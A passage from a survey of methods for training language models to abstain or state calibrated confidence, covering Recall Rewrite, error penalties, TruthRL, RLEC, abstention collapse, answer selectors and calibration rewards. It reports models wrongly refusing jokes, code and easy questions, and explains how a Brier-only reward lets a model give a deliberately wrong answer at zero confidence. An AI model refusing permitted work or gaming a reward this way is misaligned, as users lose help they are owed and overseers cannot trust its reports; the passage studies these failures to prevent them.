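Recall Rewrite mainly made the model more likely to refuse. The model got slightly better at separating the two kinds of question on one test, stayed the same on another and got worse on the third. The biography results suggest better targeting, but the biographies are of real people of varying fame, which gives a model more cues to use. Spotting an invented concept or a false premise is also a different task from recognizing that one has forgotten a birth year.

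Some false refusals came directly from the training data. The helper replaced seven answers with refusals even though it had removed no claims from them. One of the seven answered a logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food today could have eaten pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the helper had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge. Answers to requests for code were especially affected, and even the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" was replaced with a refusal.

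The fine-tuned model picked up the same fault, refusing 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, which tests instruction following. Most of those prompts asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. The refusals account for the entire drop in its IFEval score, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has been removed. That would fix only the seven clearest cases, so a developer would probably also need to exempt creative tasks and code.

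### Wrong labels, expiring labels and cost

The known and unknown labels contain errors too. One training answer included the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about it asked for both the city and the year, and nine of the model's ten answers gave the right year. But the model named a wrong city for three of the questions, one more than the rule allows, so the claim was deleted. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, was kept because its questions mentioned Kraków. About 5% of the deleted claims were supported by at least six of the ten answers. Another 19% were not contradicted by any answer and were deleted only because too few answers stated the whole claim.

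Labels that are correct before fine-tuning can become wrong during it, because fine-tuning changes what the model can produce. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, sorted facts into Gekhman's four categories, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on only the MaybeKnown ones, and then tested all the facts again. Of the WeaklyKnown facts, 31% had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, while 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped at least one category, though the model had trained on neither group. Some of this movement is chance, because the labels are based on random samples, but a repeat test of the original model suggested that fine-tuning caused a significant part of it.

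After the first round of training, Li and colleagues relabelled the facts and trained again on those that had become MaybeKnown, mixed with some HighlyKnown ones. Training accurate refusals is harder, because an "I don't know" that was right for the base model may be wrong once the model has been trained on it. Each new base model also needs a new set of labels.

The GPT-5-mini fees for Recall Rewrite were $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per training answer, so a million answers of similar length would cost around $13,000. The base model would also have to generate about 115 short answers for each training answer. Becker and colleagues think large training sets will need a cheaper test. For a well-funded developer, however, the bigger limit may be the difficulty of writing good questions about code, long reasoning or specialist subjects.

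### Lowering confidence instead of deleting claims

Other recent methods leave the text of the demonstrations alone. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, gave each sentence of a training answer a risk score according to how poorly supported its facts seemed. PRISM adds to the ordinary SFT loss a penalty that grows as the model becomes more confident in the factual words of a risky sentence:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t \,\bigl(-\log(1 - p_t)\bigr)$$

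Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives the demonstrated word, $N$ is the number of factual words, and $\alpha_t$ is the sentence's risk, or zero where the penalty doesn't apply. The penalty applies only if the demonstrated word is the model's most probable word and would remain so after its probability was cut in proportion to the risk. Suppose the word has a probability of 80% and the risk is 0.5. The cut would lower that probability to 40% and triple the probabilities of all the other words. If the runner-up started at 10%, it would reach 30% and the penalty would apply. If it started at 15%, it would reach 45% and overtake the demonstrated word, so PRISM wouldn't apply the penalty.

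The gains were small. The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-4B, two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried did worse than ordinary SFT. The risk scores measure how well a statement is supported, not whether the model being trained can recall it. All three tests supply reference text, so they show little about recall and nothing about abstention.

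The same experiments included two competing methods. NOVA compares each training answer (here written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3) with ten answers from the model being trained, and drops the examples that look unfamiliar. SEAL adds a reject option to the model's vocabulary, which the model can favour over an unfamiliar word during training. Both raised Qwen3-8B's score by about two points, but NOVA lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by more than four. Dropping whole examples also removes what the model could have learned from them about following instructions, which may explain part of that loss.

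### Published training recipes

Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 4B on the data for Tülu 3, a much larger public collection from the Allen Institute for AI. On the biography test, the resulting model refused to write one of the 500 biographies, and 34.4% of its claims were supported, so more SFT data did not make it more cautious.

OLMo 3 is more informative because its developers published a version of the model after each stage of training. The second stage trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third uses RL on tasks that a program can check.

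| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Official, after RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| SFT on Open Assistant answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Recall Rewrite on the same answers | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

In the official recipe, nearly all the caution appeared after SFT. Preference training increased both refusals and supported claims, whereas Recall Rewrite increased refusals but reduced the number of supported claims. On WildHalu, however, the Recall Rewrite model had the highest share of supported claims, 82.7% compared with 78.5% for the finished OLMo 3.

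Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made more than twice as many supported claims (6,100). Alibaba trained it on different and far more extensive data, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training helped. Becker and colleagues did not test whether rewritten demonstrations would improve a model that also goes through the later training stages.

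## Rewarding right answers, abstentions and errors differently

Rewritten demonstrations specify in advance which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning can instead let the model choose whether to answer and then score its response, so what it learns depends heavily on the scoring. If only right answers earn points, as in the birth-year example, even a guess that is unlikely to be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

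Kalai and colleagues compare accuracy-based rankings to an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so it looks like the better model.

### How grading keeps guesses alive

On this account, fabrication starts in pretraining and survives because of grading. The pretraining half rests on a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Take a base model and use it as a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Test the classifier on a mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that

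$$\text{error rate of the model} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate of the classifier} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures poor calibration, which pretraining keeps small. Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about the true half of the mixture, an error rate of 50%. The formula then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

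The bound guarantees errors only while the model stays calibrated in this sense. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large. In principle, then, later training could remove fabrication altogether. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't because benchmarks rarely reward models for expressing uncertainty. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gives any credit for it, and it gives very little.

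They also showed how judging models by accuracy can lead a developer to reject a useful fix. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the prompt stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the version with the consistency check did better at every error penalty. This included a penalty of zero, where the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers.

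### Training for right answers alone

That experiment concerns how developers choose between models. The comparison runs in *TruthRL*, a study of a better reward, show the effect of using such scores in training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama's average results when it had to answer from memory. The last column is calculated from the others.

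| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| SFT on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| RL, only right answers rewarded | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| RL on preferences | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 74% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| RL with three rewards (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

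Rewarding only right answers eliminated the model's abstentions. Per hundred questions, it gave between four and five more right answers and about ten more wrong ones. Song, Shi and Zhao reported a similar loss of refusals in 2025 and called it a "hallucination tax" on RL.

Preference training had less predictable effects. When answering from memory, the preference-trained Llama abstained slightly more than the original and still got far fewer questions right. When the prompt included retrieved documents, preference training raised the model's accuracy from 37.7% to 42.9% and cut errors from 54.1% to 49.6%. In OLMo 3's official recipe, preference training greatly increased refusals to write biographies. The effect depends on whether the raters, or the model used in their place, rate an honest refusal above a plausible guess, so there is no reason to expect it to go in one direction.

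The older evidence on calibration is more consistent. Kalai and colleagues point out that, in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the base model was well calibrated and later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. Kadavath's preference-trained models were also badly calibrated, though a simple correction largely fixed this.

Damage to discrimination would be harder to repair, and RL for correctness can cause it too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, rewarded three models only for right answers. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every test. For the two Qwen models, the AUROC of their confidence signals mostly changed little. For Llama 3.1 8B, signals such as token probabilities and agreement between samples often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to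 the trained model's internal activity held up better, so the information seems to have survived inside the model, though its outputs no longer reflected it.

### The bar that a penalty sets

The obvious remedy is to make errors cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose L and an abstention earn 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, so the model faces the same rule as people who can withhold answers. It should answer when

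$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the bar is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. The bar rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. In the birth-year example, the model gave 1931 a probability of 40%. With a penalty of 1, answering "1931" has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of one half, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points, so the model should answer.

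The same bar can be set with different scores. Giving 75% credit for an abstention and none for an error is equivalent to a penalty of 3, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues note, only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. Someone still has to choose the bar, and the choice should depend on how much harm an error would do. A wrong capacity limit for a lift could do much more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

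A model can apply the rule only if it knows p, which the rule doesn't supply. Kang's experiment with different rewards for abstaining had shown that small models respond to such incentives. The later work examines how well they choose which questions to decline.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1. Their training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average and training favours them. If right answers outnumber errors, the average is above zero, which is the reward for abstaining, so training discourages abstentions. The model therefore learns which questions to decline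 from its own right and wrong answers, without anyone labelling facts as known or unknown.

In the table above, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% of questions and its right answers by about one percentage point. The model trained with SFT to say "I don't know" abstained nearly as often, but it was no more selective about which questions it answered. 63% of the answers it still gave were wrong, about the same as before training, compared with 40% for TruthRL. Qwen lost more right answers with TruthRL, falling from 22.7% to 18.6% of questions, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

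Wei and colleagues also tried labeling a question as unknown if the original model had missed it in all 256 attempts, and giving a point for abstaining on it. This lowered the average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2 with retrieved documents. They think the labels became outdated as the model learned, the same problem that affects rewritten demonstrations.

Changing the reward for abstaining should change how confident a model must be before it answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining set that threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. Llama models trained with these rewards abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the CRAG questions when given retrieved documents, and 68%, 74% and 76% of their answers were right. Abstention and accuracy both rose as intended, but raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 improved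 accuracy only slightly. It removed 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions and 6.1 right ones. That is roughly what should happen when the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, since the model should then also withhold answers that are 50% to 75% likely to be right.

### A bar that the user sets

Training with a single penalty for errors gives a model one level of caution. Stating a confidence target in the prompt would be more useful. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a model on randomly chosen targets, each with a matching penalty, but the model ignored the targets. He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and traced much of it to the division by the standard deviation.

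In a group of eight responses with four abstentions and four errors, a penalty of 1 makes the average reward −0.5, so each abstention is 0.5 above the average and each error 0.5 below. With a penalty of 9, these gaps grow to 4.5. But the standard deviation also grows from 0.5 to 4.5, so dividing the gaps by it gives +1 for abstentions and −1 for errors under both penalties. The model therefore receives the same training signal whether the user asked for 50% or 90% reliability. The penalty still affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions together, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

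Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This creates another problem, because a target of 99% implies a penalty of 99, and a few such questions can swamp the rest of the training. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a target t by

$$(1-t)^{b}$$

and raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Since the factor is the same for every response to a question, it doesn't move the bar. It only limits how strongly the high targets pull. The schedule matters a good deal. With b fixed at 0, the model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1 the model hardly distinguished the targets at all.

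He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% made the 4-billion-parameter model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which gives the user real control but is still well short of 90%. The training reduced the model's ability only slightly. When told to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

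The average combines very different results for mathematics and factual recall. On AIME competition problems, the 30-billion-parameter model met its targets. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy was on average 37 points below the target. Averaged over all the targets, it scored −0.13 points per question there and −0.015 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge, whereas always abstaining would have scored zero on both. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions usually reflect missing facts, which leaves less room for telling solvable questions from unsolvable ones. But the model could answer only 8% of SimpleQA-Verified correctly, so declining nearly everything would have been a good policy at almost any target. It evidently didn't recognise how little it knew, whereas a model working through a maths problem can at least detect that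 it is stuck.

### How refusals can spread

A penalty can also make a model decline questions it would answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analysed how this happens. (The "KL anchor" is the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.) They describe the model's leaning towards answering a question by a number v, which gives a probability σ(v) of answering. If q is the chance that its answer is right, training changes v in proportion to

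$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[(1+L)\,q - L - \beta\,(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

Inside the square brackets, (1 + L)q − L is the average reward for answering, and the last term pulls the model back towards its original leaning v₀ with strength β. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push to start again from either the reward or the pull towards v₀.

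If every question had its own v, this would only slow training down, since the bracketed terms would still push each v in the right direction. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. By the time the easy questions should be reversing this, their effect on training has weakened. The training curve doesn't reveal the problem, because average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

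Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything must lose points on average. If half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half a 20% chance, the average is 55%. A penalty of 1 is then safe, but a penalty of 4.5, which puts the bar at 82%, is not.
- The decisions about different questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so that the model can't easily push easy and hard questions far apart.
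- Abstaining must be something the model chooses during training. The collapse disappears if the model always answers and someone applies the bar to its reported confidence afterwards.

The first condition is common on difficult factual tests. Che and colleagues cite results showing that at least 33 leading models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for each error.

They then produced the collapse in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard questions that met the first condition. The model had to start each response with a token for either answering or refusing. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from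 the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that this signal had made the model stop answering easy questions.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It abstained on nearly every question for about 6,000 more updates and then recovered. Few developers would wait that long or know that the model might recover.

The division by the standard deviation causes separate trouble here. Suppose a model now answers so rarely that a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer. After the division, the lone answer's result is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. For a group of size G, the average push towards answering is

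$$q\sqrt{G-1} - (1-q)\sqrt{G-1} = (2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is positive whenever q is above one half, so the threshold for answering drops to 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, training then encourages answers with a 50–82% chance of being right, which the penalty was chosen to prevent. The threshold drops when the model answers less than about once per group. At higher answer rates, enough groups contain a mixture of outcomes for the penalty to take effect, and the model moves back towards abstaining. Its answer rate on questions in this range therefore settles at a level that depends on the group size. Methods that subtract the average without dividing avoid this problem, but they can still collapse.

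TruthRL avoids the shifted bar because its penalty of 1 already puts the bar at 50%. Che and colleagues also suggest that its training data may not have met the first condition, but Wei's own results make that doubtful for questions answered from memory. The Llama model trained on correctness alone answered every CRAG question and got 42.8% right, so answering everything would have lost points at a penalty of 1. Yet TruthRL answered 55% of those questions. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, something else must have kept it answering. Perhaps its signals for different questions were separate enough, or perhaps it helped that the model could abstain in its own words, which Che's experiments didn't allow.

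*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a small network trained to cross a maze or retreat to a safe square nearby. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, retreating 0.4 and failing 0. Within a few updates, the network retreated every time. This happened at every tested retreat reward of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network almost never retreated, so useful behaviour appeared only in a narrow range between.

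Their remedy changes what training maximises. For a reward c for the safe option, it maximises

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\bigl(1-P(\text{error})\bigr)$$

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 20%, so the incentive to succeed doesn't weaken when success becomes rare. The most cautious language model trained this way made errors on 8.9% of AIME problems, compared with 79.1% for the model rewarded only for success, and its solve rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Like RLEC's best results, this result is from mathematics.

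### Training the answerer or training a selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They scored a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds τ. They tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which RL training had not used.

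For RL, the researchers trained four variants on 504 trivia questions, using three random seeds for each variant. The variants differed in how many responses the method compared at once, whether the model was trained on each question at one bar or three, and whether the penalty matched the bar stated in the prompt. For the other approach, they had the original model answer each of 2,000 questions four times, then trained a copy of it, the selector, to predict whether each answer was right from the question and answer alone. They adjusted the selector's probabilities using 500 further questions and showed an answer only if its probability was above the bar. As a low-compute baseline, they did the same with the original model's own judgement of its answers.

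The table averages results over the two bars and, for trained methods, over the three seeds. "Wrong" is the share of shown answers that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open answered | NQ-Open wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the bar | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best RL variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
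| Original model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The RL models were far more careful than the original model given the same instruction. In earlier experiments with three models, training with an error penalty had also beaten training on correctness alone every time, by 0.13 to 0.45 points. So the penalty helped, but none of the changes between variants gave a reliable gain. For example, matching the penalty to the stated bar improved the TriviaQA score with two seeds and lowered it with the third. The best variant also scored below the baseline, which required no training of the model.

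The selector beat the baseline with every seed. Most of its extra coverage came at the 85% bar, where the baseline showed only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector showed 20.9%. At the 65% bar, both showed about the same number of answers, but 16.2% of the selector's were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the baseline's. Training the selector took under 40 minutes per run, compared with about two hours for RL.

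On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below zero. The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than the baseline did, but the probabilities it had learned from TriviaQA didn't fit the harder set, and 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong. Some of these were right answers worded differently, because the grading program required an exact match. In a check of 150 responses, reviewers found 40 that the program had wrongly marked as errors. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, with an interval that included zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that using the selector there is better than never answering, or firmly show that it is worse.

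### Why TruthRL and RLEC look better

Strict grading may have hurt the RL runs more than it hurt the selector. If a program marks a right answer as wrong during training, RL trains the model to withhold a fact it knows. TruthRL used a language model as its grader, and three different graders gave similar results at test time. Terven's variants also trained on less data, with three passes over 504 questions, while RLEC trained on 30,000 examples for five passes.

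Raising the bar in the prompt from 65% to 85% reduced the coverage of Terven's models by only about two points, even when the penalty changed with it. The reward may explain this, because it is exactly RLEC's with b fixed at 1, the setting at which He's models also failed to tell the targets apart. Division by the standard deviation can't be the cause, since Terven and colleagues had already left it out.

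The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with the original model and with other training methods, but not with a calibrated filter like Terven's. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with three models and three sets of factual questions. They set a filter on the original model to answer exactly as many questions as TruthRL did, then compared error rates. On average, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for a filter based on agreement between samples.

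TruthRL had the advantage because it had become better at answering, not at choosing when to abstain. The original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 85% of those that the filter declined. So Zhang and colleagues trained the models on correctness alone, which removes abstentions, and added a filter that reads the model's internal activity. This combination got 26.0% of its answers wrong at the same coverage. Its small lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases, much less than in Wei's own test, whereas a filter's cut-off can be set anywhere.

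For a developer who controls the whole system, training the model for accuracy and filtering its answers afterwards is therefore at least as good as training it to abstain, and easier to adjust. But the filter has to be deployed with the model, because anyone who runs the model without it gets a confident answer to nearly every question.

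## Training a model to state how confident it is

A developer can also let the model answer every question and train it to state its confidence in each answer. "1931, 40% confident" is more useful than "1931" or "I don't know" because it gives the reader both the best guess and a warning to check it. Readers can also decide how confident an answer must be for their own purposes. But demonstrations written by people don't supply the right numbers, because they reflect the writer's knowledge rather than the model's.

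### Turning the model's results into labels

One solution is to keep SFT but calculate the confidence labels from the model's own accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, did this with GPT-3 and 21 types of arithmetic problem. They split each type into sub-tasks, for example by the number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each. If it got 61% of a sub-task right, they paired every answer it gave there, right or wrong, with the label "61%". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these labeled answers.

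The training set contained about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, and GPT-3's median accuracy across the sub-tasks was 21%. The researchers then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. On these questions, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, which was better than the 0.341 it would have scored by always giving the single number that worked best in training. But on multiplication and division, its stated confidence was no better than that constant number.

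These labels reflect how often the model answers a type of question correctly, rather than whether a particular answer is correct. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so even "10 × 10 = 100" could receive a low label. A model can fit such labels by learning which types of question it is bad at.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) graded each answer and trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict the grade. About 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as 20,000. To test what the models had learned, the researchers kept the grades but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the grade. Models trained this way did clearly worse than those trained on the real answers, and about as well as a small classifier that used the original model's internal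 activity. The learned confidence therefore comes partly from recognising hard questions and partly from checking the answer against the question.

The trained ability to judge confidence seemed to depend little on private self-knowledge. Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. The method used one set of weights to answer and another to judge, so the training didn't change the answers.

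### Why a score for confidence alone invites cheating

Lin and colleagues chose SFT partly because it was easier to run, though they thought RL with a proper scoring rule would be more principled. In RL, the model answers a question and states a confidence, and a program scores the pair. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, rewards honest confidence in any given answer. But RL can also change which answer the model gives, and the model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, which is easier than finding one that is certainly right.

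Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right. The table gives its average reward when the reward is the negative Brier score, and when a right answer also earns 1 point.

| What the model does | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer, states 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives its best answer, states 100% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gives a wrong answer on purpose, states 0% | 0 | 0 |

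With the Brier score alone, the last row is the best policy. The extra point makes honest effort worth more. If the model has probability p of being right and says so, it earns on average

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with p, so a more reliable answer always earns more. In the birth-year example, the model earns an average of 0.16 points by answering "1931" and stating 40%, and 0.09 by answering "1932" and stating 30%. If it answers "1931" and states 100%, it loses 0.2 points on average.

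### Training the answer and the confidence together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this combined reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and finally its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several supplied paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model couldn't answer many of them from the text.

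The test questions came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RL, only right answers rewarded | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
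| The same, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained only for right answers gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. These scores had an AUROC of 0.50, so they were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR made the scores useful but lowered accuracy by about one point. It also did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers.

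Yet the average probability that the correctness-trained model gave to the tokens of its answer still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69, though its calibration error was 0.36. On these questions, RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to express a signal that correctness training had left unused. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model on factual questions with the same reward and examined its internal activity at the point where it states its confidence. Training had sharpened a pattern related to confidence that was already present in the original model. The share of the model's errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, while its accuracy rose slightly.

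Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis was responsible for the improved calibration. Calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, and fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when they asked the correctness-trained model to write one. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer who only prompts a model to reflect on its doubts should expect a much smaller one.

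In mathematics, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but its AUROC of 0.67 was well below the separate judge's 0.78. The gap closed when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful doubt written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. On other subjects, however, that version often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line instruction not to do this raised its accuracy on those subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

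If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in the distinct answers should also add up to no more than 100%. The totals for a model trained with RLCR were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other question sets, so the model could still be confident in two contradictory answers when asked the same question twice.

### Training only the confidence

Cheating is impossible if training can't change the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had the model answer first, treated the answer as fixed, and then trained only the tokens in which it stated a confidence from 0 to 10. They used a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, where q is the stated confidence as a fraction:

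$$R = \begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

This logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain errors much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer loses 2.3 points at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, while the corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.98. Because a wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, the researchers cut off the most extreme values.

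They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA questions, which it had to answer from memory.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Token probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated number, after training | 0.023 | 0.859 |

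Accuracy stayed at 63%. The trained confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other signal. It takes only a few extra tokens, whereas measuring agreement requires generating several complete answers. Stated confidence also improved greatly in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen 2.5 models. For the smaller Qwen model, AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.907, although a calibration error of 0.148 remained.

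These gains are larger than those in most experiments that give people feedback on their confidence, where calibration improves but discrimination often doesn't. A likely reason is that the untrained model's token probabilities were already a fairly good guide to its errors, but its stated confidence hardly reflected those probabilities.

Training only the stated confidence doesn't always work this well. Damani and colleagues used a Brier reward to train the confidence of a model they had already trained for correctness. Its calibration error fell to 0.08, but its AUROC reached only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not which questions it got right. They suspect that correctness training had made the model a poor starting point. The tasks also differed (HotpotQA tests reading and TriviaQA tests recall), so it isn't clear which difference explains the weaker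 result.

### When a model gains by failing

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe when training can change both the answer and the confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require that

- higher confidence never earns less on a right answer or more on a wrong one,
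- the model does best by stating its true probability of being right, and
- a model that states this probability never earns less by having a better chance of being right.

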